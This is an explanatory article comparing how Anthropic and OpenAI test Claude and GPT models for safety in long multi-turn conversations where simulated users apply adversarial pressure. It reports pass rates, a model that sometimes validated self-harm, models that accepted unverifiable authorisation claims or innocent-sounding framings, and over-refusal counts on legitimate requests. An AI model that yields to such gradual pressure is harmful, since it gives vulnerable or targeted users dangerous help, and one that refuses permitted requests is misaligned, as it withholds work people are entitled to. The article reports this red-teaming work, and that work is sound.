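Anthropic tests its Claude models by having other models play the user. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety results, Anthropic (2026) describes a test on elections in which the simulated user follows instructions from the company's policy experts and tries over several messages to get Claude to break rules, such as the one against spreading false information about how to vote. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, responded appropriately throughout 99 percent of these conversations when reached through the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, and 98 percent in the claude.ai app. The older Haiku 4.5 did so in 93 percent of conversations through the API and 87 percent in the app.

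Haiku 5.5 also responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests sent as single messages, and refused only one of 300 legitimate ones. So its few failures appeared only under sustained pressure, and it improved on Haiku 4.5 without refusing everything. Its multi-turn scores were the highest of any recent model Anthropic tested, including much more capable ones.

How good a 99 percent rate is depends on how long the conversations were, and the summary gives their length only as "several messages". If the risk of failure were the same at every turn, a model that passed 99 percent of five-turn conversations would pass only about 90 percent of 50-turn ones.

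Larger models have made less steady progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that in multi-turn testing the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about tracking and surveillance and those about influence operations. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards), released three weeks earlier, reports multi-turn results about level with those of Mythos 5. The same card notes that the model accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. An example of such a claim would be a manager saying that head office has approved the award.

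Opus 5, from July, had a weakness closer to gradual persuasion. In multi-turn tests on child safety, Anthropic found that the model consistently refused to give meaningful help with abuse, but sometimes accepted an innocent-sounding framing until the bad intent became clear. Anthropic also found that its replies in some conversations about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than desirable, which gives a patient user more information to use.

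Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of multi-turn scenarios about suicide and self-harm and Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.1. The company thinks the newer models are better at acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them. It also tests whether Claude can correct course in real conversations that have already become concerning, a test similar to OpenAI's seeded one.

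The later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier ones in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping, and the company changed the system prompt again, which only partly helped. Businesses that use the model through the API don't get these instructions and would have to write their own.

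A system prompt doesn't always help, either. Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests better with one, in both single messages and conversations. But both Haiku models did slightly worse on the election conversations in the app, where the system prompt applies, than through the API, where it doesn't.

### How much of this is multi-turn training?

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test conversation | Past models wrote the bad earlier replies | A simulated user and the tested model, or real people and a model |
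| Stated length | "Very long" | "Several messages" in the election test |
| Safeguards outside the model | Safety summaries, blocking classifiers, break reminders | System prompt on claude.ai, classifiers for some subjects |
| Model tested without the system prompt | Not reported for the long-conversation tests | Yes, through the API |
| Training that bears on long conversations | Noticing warning signs that build up over time | Only a general description of training |

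Anthropic's results are easier to interpret because it tests through the API as well as in the app. Haiku 5.5's lead over Haiku 4.5 through the API can't come from a system prompt, so it must come from the model. But the two models differ in far more than their safety training, and the published description of that training is very broad. Anthropic lists public and private data, synthetic data from other models, and further training meant to make the assistant follow the company's written principles. It also pays crowdworkers for adversarial testing but doesn't specify whether their conversations become training data. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in that part of the system card, as reported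 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI has disclosed somewhat more about its aims. It uses a training method called safe completions, which teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can, such as a partial or general answer, where an older model might have refused. Its May 2026 update is the clearest public case of a company changing a model's training because of how risk develops over a conversation. OpenAI has also described its trained attacker, GPT-Red, in detail, though that work mainly concerns prompt injection.

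In describing its long-conversation work, neither company says whether the training conversations came from people, scripts or other models, how long they were, or whether the reward applied to each reply, the last reply or the whole conversation. The October gains in GPT-5 could have come from a few thousand expert-written replies to single messages, adversarial training on long conversations, or both, and the published scores don't show which.
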